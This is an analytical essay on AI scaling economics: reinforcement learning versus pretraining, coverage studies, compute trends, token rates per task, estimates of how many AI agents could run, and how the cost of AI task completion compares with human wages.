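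Gains outside the subject of the training are harder to predict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. In both runs, predictions were more accurate for mathematics than for programming and planning.

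Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. They used chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Their results fit this relationship:

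score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute for reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. A lower loss gives a higher score for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and more pretraining text makes the score rise faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

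Pretraining thus makes reinforcement learning more productive, and the best split between them changes with the budget. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's best share of total compute rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues extrapolated to the best model size for each budget and got shares of about 20% to 28% for models with 50 million to 680 million parameters. If anything similar holds for large language models, a developer who already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would do better to increase both than to keep increasing only one.

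In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) successfully predicted results for agents that play video games at up to 100 times the compute. But in one of their two games, the best model size did not always grow with the compute budget, and they argue against expecting a scaling law for every environment.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones

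Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reinforcement learning methods then in use only helped models find answers they could already produce. If so, pretraining limits how far those methods can go. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts.

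A made-up case with two problems shows how accuracy can rise while coverage falls:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 60% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average accuracy, one attempt | 5.5% | 30% |
| Average coverage, 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at A, but it has also suppressed the rare approach that worked on B.

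To check whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

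The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* described what this could mean for forecasts. Base models were still unreliable on many important tasks even with 400 attempts. If that reliability is an upper limit for the trained model, reinforcement learning will stop producing improvements and progress will again depend on pretraining.

Later experiments found that training could either lower or raise coverage. On most of the mathematics tests that Cheng and colleagues ran, training raised accuracy but lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the mathematics training set reversed the effect on coverage in one programming benchmark.

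Cheng and colleagues also found that the average number of distinct strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. In one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search. The base model might have found that search with more attempts, so this does not prove that training created it.

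The effect is easier to see in chess, because Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also made wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why coverage hardly improved in the larger models.

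"Drawing out" an ability may still change what a model can do in practice. If a task has 100 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99%, the model completes it 37% of the time. The original model could already do each step, but it would have less than a 1% chance of completing the task even once in 256 attempts. Coverage on short problems with known answers is therefore weak evidence of how far reinforcement learning can extend longer work. Most of the evidence for a limit also comes from small models and short training runs.

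### What happened to pretraining

Ord begins with the claim that the growth of pretraining "stalled out", which is fair for the models people were using. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

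One of those large runs produced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It used an estimated 10 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI's chief system architect said in a discussion, recorded in the notes page *GPT 4.5*, that the company had to spread the training over more than one computer cluster. The model disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller Claude model and regarded this as a disaster.

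Scaling up pretraining still improved models, though reasoning training could do so with less compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* extrapolated from the scores of Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months and so differed mainly in compute. It found that GPT-4.5 was at least as good as its extra compute predicted.

Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 uses illustrative prices. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, the new methods would give similar overall performance with a $20 million base and the same $2 million of further training, for about a tenth of the total cost. This example relies on the same rough tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated, so it is not independent evidence for their figure.

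The saving explains why a smaller training run could produce a better model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more time and more experiments, and OpenAI also needed suitable training problems while competitors were gaining on it. Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's total spending on research computing, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

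Epoch AI expected this dip to be temporary, and in September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, according to its *AI software progress*, but a model's training compute cannot be worked out from its capability score. Leading developers rarely publish that figure. Meta gives only a relative one for Muse Spark, saying that its new pretraining methods match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

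Hardware is a better guide to what is possible. Steinhardt expected a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. To reach that figure from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022, training compute would have to grow at a steady rate of about 2.2 times a year. The table compares this path with estimates from *Slowdown After 2028*; the last two are for what the hardware could support, not for reported training runs.

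| Year | Training run or system | FLOP | Steady path to 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | OpenAI's planned site in Abilene, Texas | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | A $140 billion system, if anyone builds it | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

The essay assumes training runs of three and a half months. At the same rate, the 2026 system would take about nine months to reach 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3 times a year). The hardware for Steinhardt's 2030 model could therefore arrive well before 2030.

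It is less certain that developers will use this computing power for one enormous pretraining run. The essay estimates that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for a model that activates only 1/32 of its parameters at a time, would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens, far more than the available text. Some of the computing power could go into reinforcement learning or video instead. Much smaller runs have also produced capable models, so the largest affordable training run no longer indicates the size of the model people will use. *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* includes an estimate of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the pretraining behind DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025, less than a sixth of GPT-4's.

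### Feeding expensive reasoning back into training

Computing spent on answers can also become part of training. DeepMind used this approach in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program and the forerunner of the AlphaZero method that Jones used for Hex. Its training repeated a cycle:

1. **Amplify.** A neural network suggests moves, and a search explores where they lead. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
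2. **Distil.** Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the better move immediately, without the search.
3. **Repeat.** The next search starts from better suggestions and finds stronger moves again.

With a language model, the compute-intensive step can be a long chain of thought, many attempts at the same problem, or both. A checker selects the successful attempts, and the developer trains the model to produce them more readily. The reinforcement learning used to train R1-Zero does this on a small scale in every round, with 16 attempts per problem.

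DeepSeek has also carried the cycle across models, using the outputs of one reasoning model to help train the base of the next. Ho and Berg note that it built an early version of R1 from the older DeepSeek-V2.5, then trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on that version's outputs. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for the R1 it released.

This turns Ord's recurring cost of long reasoning into mostly a one-time cost to the developer, for whatever the new model has learned to do directly. Suppose a developer makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, or 10 million attempts in all. It then trains a model that does as well in one attempt as the old one did in 100. Each later question saves 99 attempts, so the developer recovers the cost of the original attempts after about 101,000 questions, which a popular service would reach very quickly. Users may then spend the saving on harder questions.

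As in R1-Zero's training, the cycle stalls on problems that the model never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limit with three rounds of training. In each round, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of its ability. They selected ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve, then trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions to them. Reinforcement learning then made the new approaches more reliable.

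Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, Cai and colleagues' method raised average coverage at 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method therefore moved the limit that Yue and colleagues had found, but it needed outside help. AlphaGo Zero needed no teacher because, under the rules of Go, every game produces a winner. A developer with the strongest language model has no better model to supply worked solutions, so it must look for a first success by making more attempts or trying easier versions of the problem.

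## 2025 and 2026: speed and number of copies recalculated

Steinhardt's main figures for 2030, five times human speed and 1.8 million work-years, depend on his assumption that people think at 500 tokens a minute, or 30,000 an hour. They are valid measures of work only if a model needs about 30,000 tokens to do what a person does in an hour, and reasoning models often need far more.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an essay for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) looked at software tasks that METR had timed people doing. For a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which is 3.3 to 33 times the 2023 rate.

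### The 2023 figures at the new rate

| | 30,000 tokens an hour (2023) | 100,000 tokens an hour | 1 million tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the training compute could do | 1.8 million work-years | 540,000 | 54,000 |
| Speed of one copy, relative to a person | 5 times | 1.5 times | 0.15 times |
| People whose output the training chips match | 1.5 million | 450,000 | 45,000 |

The number of copies running at once is the same in all three columns, because the chips in the forecast can still run 300,000 copies that each write 2,500 tokens a minute. Only how much each copy gets done changes, so the last row is 300,000 multiplied by the speed in the row above. Reducing the number of copies as well would count the extra tokens twice.

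At the slow end, a copy takes 6 hours and 40 minutes to do what a human does in an hour. Even the forecast's fastest case, 125 times human speed, falls to between about 4 and 38 times, before accounting for the communication delays that Erdil added to the calculation.

Steinhardt set aside a higher figure for thinking, 4,200 words a minute, that would have brought him close to the new rate. It equals 336,000 tokens an hour, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale. The higher figure turned out to be a better guide to what a model would need because a chain of thought is written out as text. Some of the agreement is luck, because a model's tokens can also include files and program output that it reads.

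### Tokens a model reads

Reading matters because agents do so much of it. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Most of the text the agents processed was text they had already seen. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe a hardware test that replays programming sessions in which the system can reuse stored calculations for more than 95% of the text.

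Epoch AI does not split GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens into reading and writing, though its cost estimate prices them all as output. The split could make a large difference to speed, since a model reads much faster than it writes. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the text Kimi K3 wrote made up 3.6% of the tokens in its programming work. If GPT-5's million-token tasks had the same mix, it wrote only 36,000 tokens for each hour of human work, which is close to Steinhardt's assumption. The correction to speed would then almost disappear at the slow end of the range.

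The correction to the amount of work would also shrink, because reusing a stored calculation takes little arithmetic. The stored calculation still takes up memory, which has become one of the main limits on how many agents a set of chips can run.

For some kinds of work, the 2023 rate was too high. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a translator spends an hour on 400 words. At the 2023 rate, that hour equals 30,000 tokens. A model that reads the passage and writes the translation directly processes about 1,100 tokens, so the forecast would underestimate how much of this work the model can do by a factor of about 28.

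No single rate fits every task, and the range of 100,000 to 1 million comes from one model doing one kind of work. A 2030 model might need fewer tokens for the same job because it makes fewer false starts, or it might use more because its developer has it think longer to improve its answers.

### Long chains and parallel attempts

A model generates a chain of thought one token at a time, because each forward pass takes all the earlier tokens as input. Speculative decoding and additional chips can speed up generation, within the limits that Erdil calculated. At those limits, the time a chain takes is its length divided by the maximum speed, however many chips the developer owns.

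A model can read existing text faster than it writes new text, because it can process many of the existing tokens at the same time. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* cites measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B300 chips, with one user and a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The model began its answer after 0.35 seconds, which means it read roughly 23,000 tokens a second. It then wrote 216 tokens a second, about a hundredth of its reading speed.

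Separate attempts at a problem can also run at the same time, because none depends on the others' text. At 40 tokens a second, a chain of 30,000 tokens takes 12.5 minutes. With enough chips, sixteen such attempts use 16 times the computing but take only slightly longer than one, the extra time being spent waiting for the slowest attempt and choosing among the answers. A single chain 16 times as long uses at least as much computing as the sixteen attempts and takes 3 hours and 20 minutes.

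In ARC Prize's test of the o3 preview, about 170 times as many attempts took only 11 times as long per puzzle.

Parallel attempts suit a customer who is short of time and has a good way to pick the right answer. They are less useful when later steps depend on earlier ones. If fixing a program means running it, reading the error message and then correcting the fault, a hundred agents given the job will each have to go through those steps in order.

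### What faster serving is worth

With a long chain of thought, every increase in speed shortens the wait for the answer.

| Tokens written in sequence | Time at 40 tokens a second | Time at 216 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 30,000 | 12.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 million | 6.9 hours | 77 minutes |

Both speeds are measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The slower one comes from a test on B200 chips, an earlier Nvidia design, with 64 users at once. In that test, a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output took about 29 seconds, including 4.25 seconds before the answer began. A request of the same size took about 5 seconds for the single user on the B300 system.

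At 40 tokens a second, the model nearly matches Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030, which was 42. If a task that takes a person an hour requires writing 100,000 tokens, the model finishes it in 42 minutes. If the task requires a million, the model takes about seven hours. At 216 tokens a second, those times fall to about 8 minutes and 77 minutes.

Faster service means fewer copies. The 64 users together received 2,560 tokens a second, about 12 times as many as the single user, who was served 5.4 times as fast as each of them. Under Steinhardt's k-squared rule, a 5.4-fold speed-up should have reduced total output only 2.3-fold. The two tests used different chips and perhaps different numbers of them, so this is only a rough check on the rule, but it suggests that real systems lose more output when sped up than the rule predicts.

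Because of this trade, a count of copies means little without a stated speed. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark therefore fixes the speed first. It replays real programming sessions on a computing system and adds simultaneous agents until the system can no longer respond to each one promptly and at an acceptable writing speed. Its main result is the number of agents per megawatt of electricity.

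### A hundred times more computing per task

In February 2025, Ord calculated how reasoning affects the number of copies of a model that can run, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He argued that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute for each task, the chips that trained it can handle only 1% as many tasks when it is ready. The number of copies matters for governance because it affects how much a new model can change in its first weeks.

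The 1% takes a different form depending on how the model uses the extra computing.

| Use of 100 times the computing | Tasks under way at once | Time per task | Tasks finished each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain 100 times as long | about the same | 100 times as long | 1% |
| 100 attempts in parallel | 1% | about the same | 1% |

With longer chains, the company runs as many copies as before but each is slower, so a count of running copies would not show the loss. With parallel attempts, it has a hundredth as many working groups, each as fast as a single copy was before. The table omits the extra computing and memory that very long chains need, which would reduce the number of tasks under way in the first row.

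Ord's figure assumes that the cost of a token stays fixed. A model that gained the same ability through more pretraining would usually be larger, so it would run in fewer copies too. His own rule of thumb allows a comparison:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under the rule, a hundredfold increase in inference (two orders of magnitude) is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more pretraining, or about 25 times as much. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 25 times the pretraining uses five times as much compute per token. On a fixed set of chips, this larger model could handle a fifth as many tasks as the original, and the reasoning model could handle a hundredth as many. The reasoning model could therefore handle 5% as many tasks as the larger model, although the larger model's developer would probably also have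 acquired more chips to train it.

Developers and users can also reserve the extra computing for the tasks that need it, which Ord counts as an advantage over pretraining. If one task in a hundred gets 1,000 times the usual computing and the other 99 get the usual amount, the average task uses 11 times as much, so the same chips can complete 9% as many tasks. The effect on the number of copies depends on this average, and a published score at a model's highest setting is of little use in estimating it.

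### Counting digital workers in 2025

*Counting AGIs*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the usual way to estimate how many human-level systems could run at once, which is to divide the available compute by the compute needed per system. The compute needed per system is hard to know when a system can use 100 times more on one task than on another. Denain and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by starting from the number of tokens a company already produces.

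They estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways, the first based on hardware. From press reports, they estimated that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, of which about 44%, or 480,000, ran models for users. Assuming the chips spend most of their time below full capacity, they would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. They guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so by the 2N rule each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. The hardware could therefore produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

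The second estimate started from the number of messages ChatGPT handled, which was 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that rate of growth, the number would have reached about 4 billion a day by September. At an assumed average of 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Programs that use OpenAI's models directly might add a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion.

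Combining the two gave a median estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI. That is at least plausible, since Google had reported in July that its AI models were processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

The next step converts tokens into people who work eight hours a day:

| Tokens needed for one person's working day | Basis | Workers supplied by 19 trillion tokens a day |
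|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | the 2023 rate of thinking | 80 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

Denain and colleagues combined both approaches rather than rely on one conversion, because tasks like translation need far fewer tokens than software tasks. They got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of the interval is above 80 million because the daily output is also uncertain. If OpenAI produced 100 trillion tokens a day, the 2023 rate would convert them into more than 400 million workers.

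The interval rules out some answers, although it spans a factor of 750 and is too wide for fine distinctions. At the median, OpenAI could supply more than three times as many AI workers as the world's largest employer has staff (2.1 million), but still far fewer than the global workforce. If the company assigned them all to AI research, they would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 people who then worked at the leading AI companies.

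The estimate covers only tasks that the models can do. GPT-5 could not fill 7 million jobs, since most jobs include work that it fails at no matter how many tokens it uses. The same is true of newer models. In November 2026, according to its *Our latest work* page, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

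The older approach of comparing chips with brains gives a much lower count. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for about 116,000 brains running day and night, or around 350,000 eight-hour working days. Denain and colleagues describe the brain-based count as 500 times smaller than theirs, but their published figures put the gap between 20 and 70 times, depending on whether the comparison uses working days or brains running day and night. An estimate based on what a model needs to finish a measured task is better supported than one based on an uncertain figure for the brain.

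### Why there are so many workers despite the long chains

OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 was already far above what Steinhardt's method gives for the training chips of 2030. The forecast column below comes from his published figures, with the work spread over a 1.2-year training run.

| | Training chips in the 2030 forecast | OpenAI's serving chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per day (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | about 10²⁵ |
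| Computing per token (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Tokens per day | 1.1 trillion | about 19 trillion |
| Eight-hour workers, 2023 rate | 4.5 million | 80 million |
| Eight-hour workers, GPT-5's rate | 135,000 to 1.35 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

OpenAI had less than half the computing per day but produced about 18 times as many tokens, because each token takes 35 to 210 times less computing than the forecast assumed for 2030. GPT-5 needs more tokens per task at the median, which reduces the number of workers, but the lower computing per token more than offsets this.

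The forecast was for a much larger and presumably more capable model, so a low cost per token in 2025 does not refute it. But GPT-5 also appears small for its time. Under the Chinchilla law, GPT-4.5's estimated training budget of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 1.6 trillion parameters. GPT-5 had a smaller budget, but even a tenth of GPT-4.5's would correspond to 500 billion. Epoch AI's highest guess for GPT-5's active parameters is 300 billion.

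The 2023 forecast's third assumption, that training compute determines the compute needed to generate a token, is therefore wrong, and correcting it increases the estimated number of copies.

The fourth assumption, that the training hardware sets the number of copies, also gives too low a figure. OpenAI's serving chips performed 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so in a month they did as much computing as GPT-4.5's entire training run. Under Steinhardt's method, a company could spread that computing over up to 1.2 years, so OpenAI had about 15 times the hardware the method implies for a run of that size, somewhat more than the tenfold expansion he had allowed for.

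Ord's essay gives one reason why such expansion is easy. Chips for a large training run work best in one place, with fast connections between them, but a company can serve separate users from data centres far apart, so it does not need a single site with enough electricity for every copy.

### Memory and the growth of capacity in 2026

Counts based on FLOP also leave out the time chips spend moving data, which matters more as agents handle longer text. To write each token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory, along with stored results from processing the earlier text. They can read the parameters once for many users, but must read each user's stored results separately. As an agent's record grows, the chips spend more of their time moving data while their arithmetic units sit idle. A chip with faster memory and better connections can therefore run more agents even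 if it can't perform more FLOP per second.

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026 to account for this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that a new chip can improve much more at running models than its FLOP per second suggests.

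Nine days later, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with data on chip sales. Capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6 times, while raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6 times. A given amount of raw computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If both rates continued for a second year, agent capacity would grow 21-fold over the two years and raw computing about 7-fold, so a projection based only on raw computing would be too low by a factor of three.

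The hardware improved while growth in raw computing capacity slowed. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown an average of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023.

As an illustration, growth of 4.6 times would turn Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers of 2025 into about 32 million a year later. This assumes that OpenAI's capacity grew as fast as the world's, and that its newer models use as much compute per token and as many tokens per task as GPT-5. The index measures only chips, so it doesn't show how much work a newer model can do with them.

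### Agents on the chips of 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, make a separate count that extends further ahead and leaves out training hardware. They start from projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and a bottleneck in making them. They use these shipments to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build, expressed as equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiply that number by the number of agents each chip can run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

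In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) puts the result at 30 million to 170 million agents using leading models. For Claude Fable 5, the range is 30 million to 60 million. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run. A company that chooses the most capable model may therefore be able to run only a small fraction of the copies it could run with a cheaper one.

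Agents can work all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Stewart therefore calculates that the 30 million to 170 million agents could work as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million people. This calculation doesn't adjust for the agents' speed, which Li and Bye say can be much higher than a person's.

Tokens per working day allow a rough adjustment. At 40 tokens a second, the speed of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 64 users, an agent writes 1.15 million tokens in eight hours. At 216 tokens a second, it writes 6.2 million. At GPT-5's rate, matching a person's working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so an agent at the slower speed would do between a seventh and nearly one and a half times as much work as a person. Applying these ratios to Stewart's range gives 20 million to 1 billion full-time workers.

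This range is wide mainly because of the number of tokens needed for each task. It also uses GPT-5's 2025 rate, treats all tokens as written by the model, and assumes that agents never wait for a program to finish or a person to reply. Still, its lower end is several times Epoch AI's median for OpenAI alone in 2025.

Whether anyone will run so many agents depends on demand. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so there might not be enough paid work for all the chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, however, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens has recently been growing, apparently, much faster than the capacity to supply them. Both findings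 can be true if customers want many more tokens but will pay much less for each one.

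## 2025 and 2026: whether AI work is becoming more or less affordable

In 2023, Davidson expected that once AI could do a task, it would do it for less than a person charges. Ord questioned this in his February 2025 essay on inference scaling, arguing that if a model reaches human level by thinking for a very long time, the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. OpenAI's o3 preview had just cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as a person. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the same will be true of ordinary work.

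### The price of one agent task

The 2023 calculations needed only one cost per token. Providers now charge different prices for new input, repeated input that the model has already processed, and output. The total cost also depends on how long the agent's record grows and how much thinking the user asks for.

Anthropic's list price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Suppose rereading text costs a tenth as much as reading new text. An agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and program files, and takes 40 steps to fix a bug. At each step it writes 500 tokens and receives 1,500 tokens of output from the programs it runs, so the record it rereads grows by 2,000 tokens per step.

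| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text read | 98,000 | $3.00 | $0.29 |
| Repeated text read | 2,262,000 | $0.30 | $0.68 |
| Text written | 20,000 | $15.00 | $0.30 |
| Whole task | 2,380,000 | $0.53 (average) | $1.27 |

Without the discount on repeated text, the same task would cost $7.38. A forecaster who priced every token as written text would estimate $35.70, which is 28 times the actual cost.

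The gap between the prices of written and repeated tokens is similar on a 2026 price list. The earlier breakdown of Kimi K3's programming work implies that a written token cost at least 46 times as much as a repeated one, compared with 50 times in the example above.

Longer tasks cost more per step because the agent has more to reread. Doubling the number of steps from 40 to 80 multiplies the cost by 2.7, to $3.46. Reasoning adds even more to the cost relative to its length. If the user picks a setting that adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning to each step of the 40-step task, and the agent does not keep that reasoning in its record, the number of tokens rises by only 3% but the cost nearly doubles, to $2.47.

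A projection of what AI can do affordably has to start from the cost of a finished task. The cost ratio is that cost divided by what a person would be paid for the same task. A ratio below 1 means the model is cheaper.

### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) proposed measuring an agent's cost per hour of human work. He divides the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon and such a task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model itself takes.

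METR's graphs show that horizons have grown exponentially, but they do not show how much it cost to reach them. If horizons and costs both triple each year, the model's hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster, the best models become less competitive with people even as they become more capable. Ord compares this situation to Formula 1, where the cars show what is possible but not practical.

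Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so every point on a given diagonal line has the same hourly cost. He could not use METR's total spending on each model because METR wants to find the best a model can do, so it keeps running the model until more spending stops helping, and sometimes goes far past that point.

For each model, Ord found the cheapest diagonal that touches its curve and called the point of contact the model's sweet spot. Until that point, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1%. The gain then falls below 1%, so the hourly cost rises. Eventually the curve flattens into a plateau. Ord placed the start of the plateau, which he calls the saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, though he acknowledged that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

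| | Hourly cost | Implied spending per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4, start of plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | about $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Software engineer | about $120 | |

GPT-5's horizon grows 2.7-fold between its two rows, while spending grows about 25-fold. At its full horizon, o3 costs nearly three times as much as the engineer and still fails half the time.

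Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concluded that METR's trend is partly due to unsustainable growth in inference spending, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind the trend.

The evidence for a trend is weak because the chart covers only a few models and the most expensive are OpenAI's. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, which was unusually expensive. Ord noticed this and thought the true costs might be several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars supports his suspicion, since it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. It also shows that longer horizons go with more tokens, so the correlation does not depend entirely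 on the doubtful prices.

### The cost of tasks that models complete

In a 2026 reply to Ord on LessWrong, a critic used METR's records of individual tasks to compare the costs of AI and human work. For each model, the critic selected completed tasks close in length to the model's 50% time horizon and compared the model's cost on each with the human cost METR recorded. Recent leading models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, or about $3.60 for an hour's work by an engineer paid $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

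The main disagreement is over what Ord's method measures. GPT-5 completed tasks that take people one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to results on tasks of every length, so successes on very long tasks raise it too. Above $10 per task, most of the increase in GPT-5's horizon came from 4- to 16-hour tasks. Those tasks need a large budget, and Ord divides that budget by a horizon much shorter than the tasks.

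As a simplified example, suppose a model does one-hour tasks for $2 and four-hour tasks for $20 ($5 an hour). With a limit of $2 per task, it completes only the short tasks, and its fitted horizon is 1.2 hours. Raising the limit to $20 lets it complete a few four-hour tasks, which lifts the horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $20 by 1.6 hours to get $12.50 an hour, although no task cost more than $5 an hour. In METR's data, the critic found that this kind of calculation overstated the median hourly cost by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model, and such a variable error can also create a false trend.

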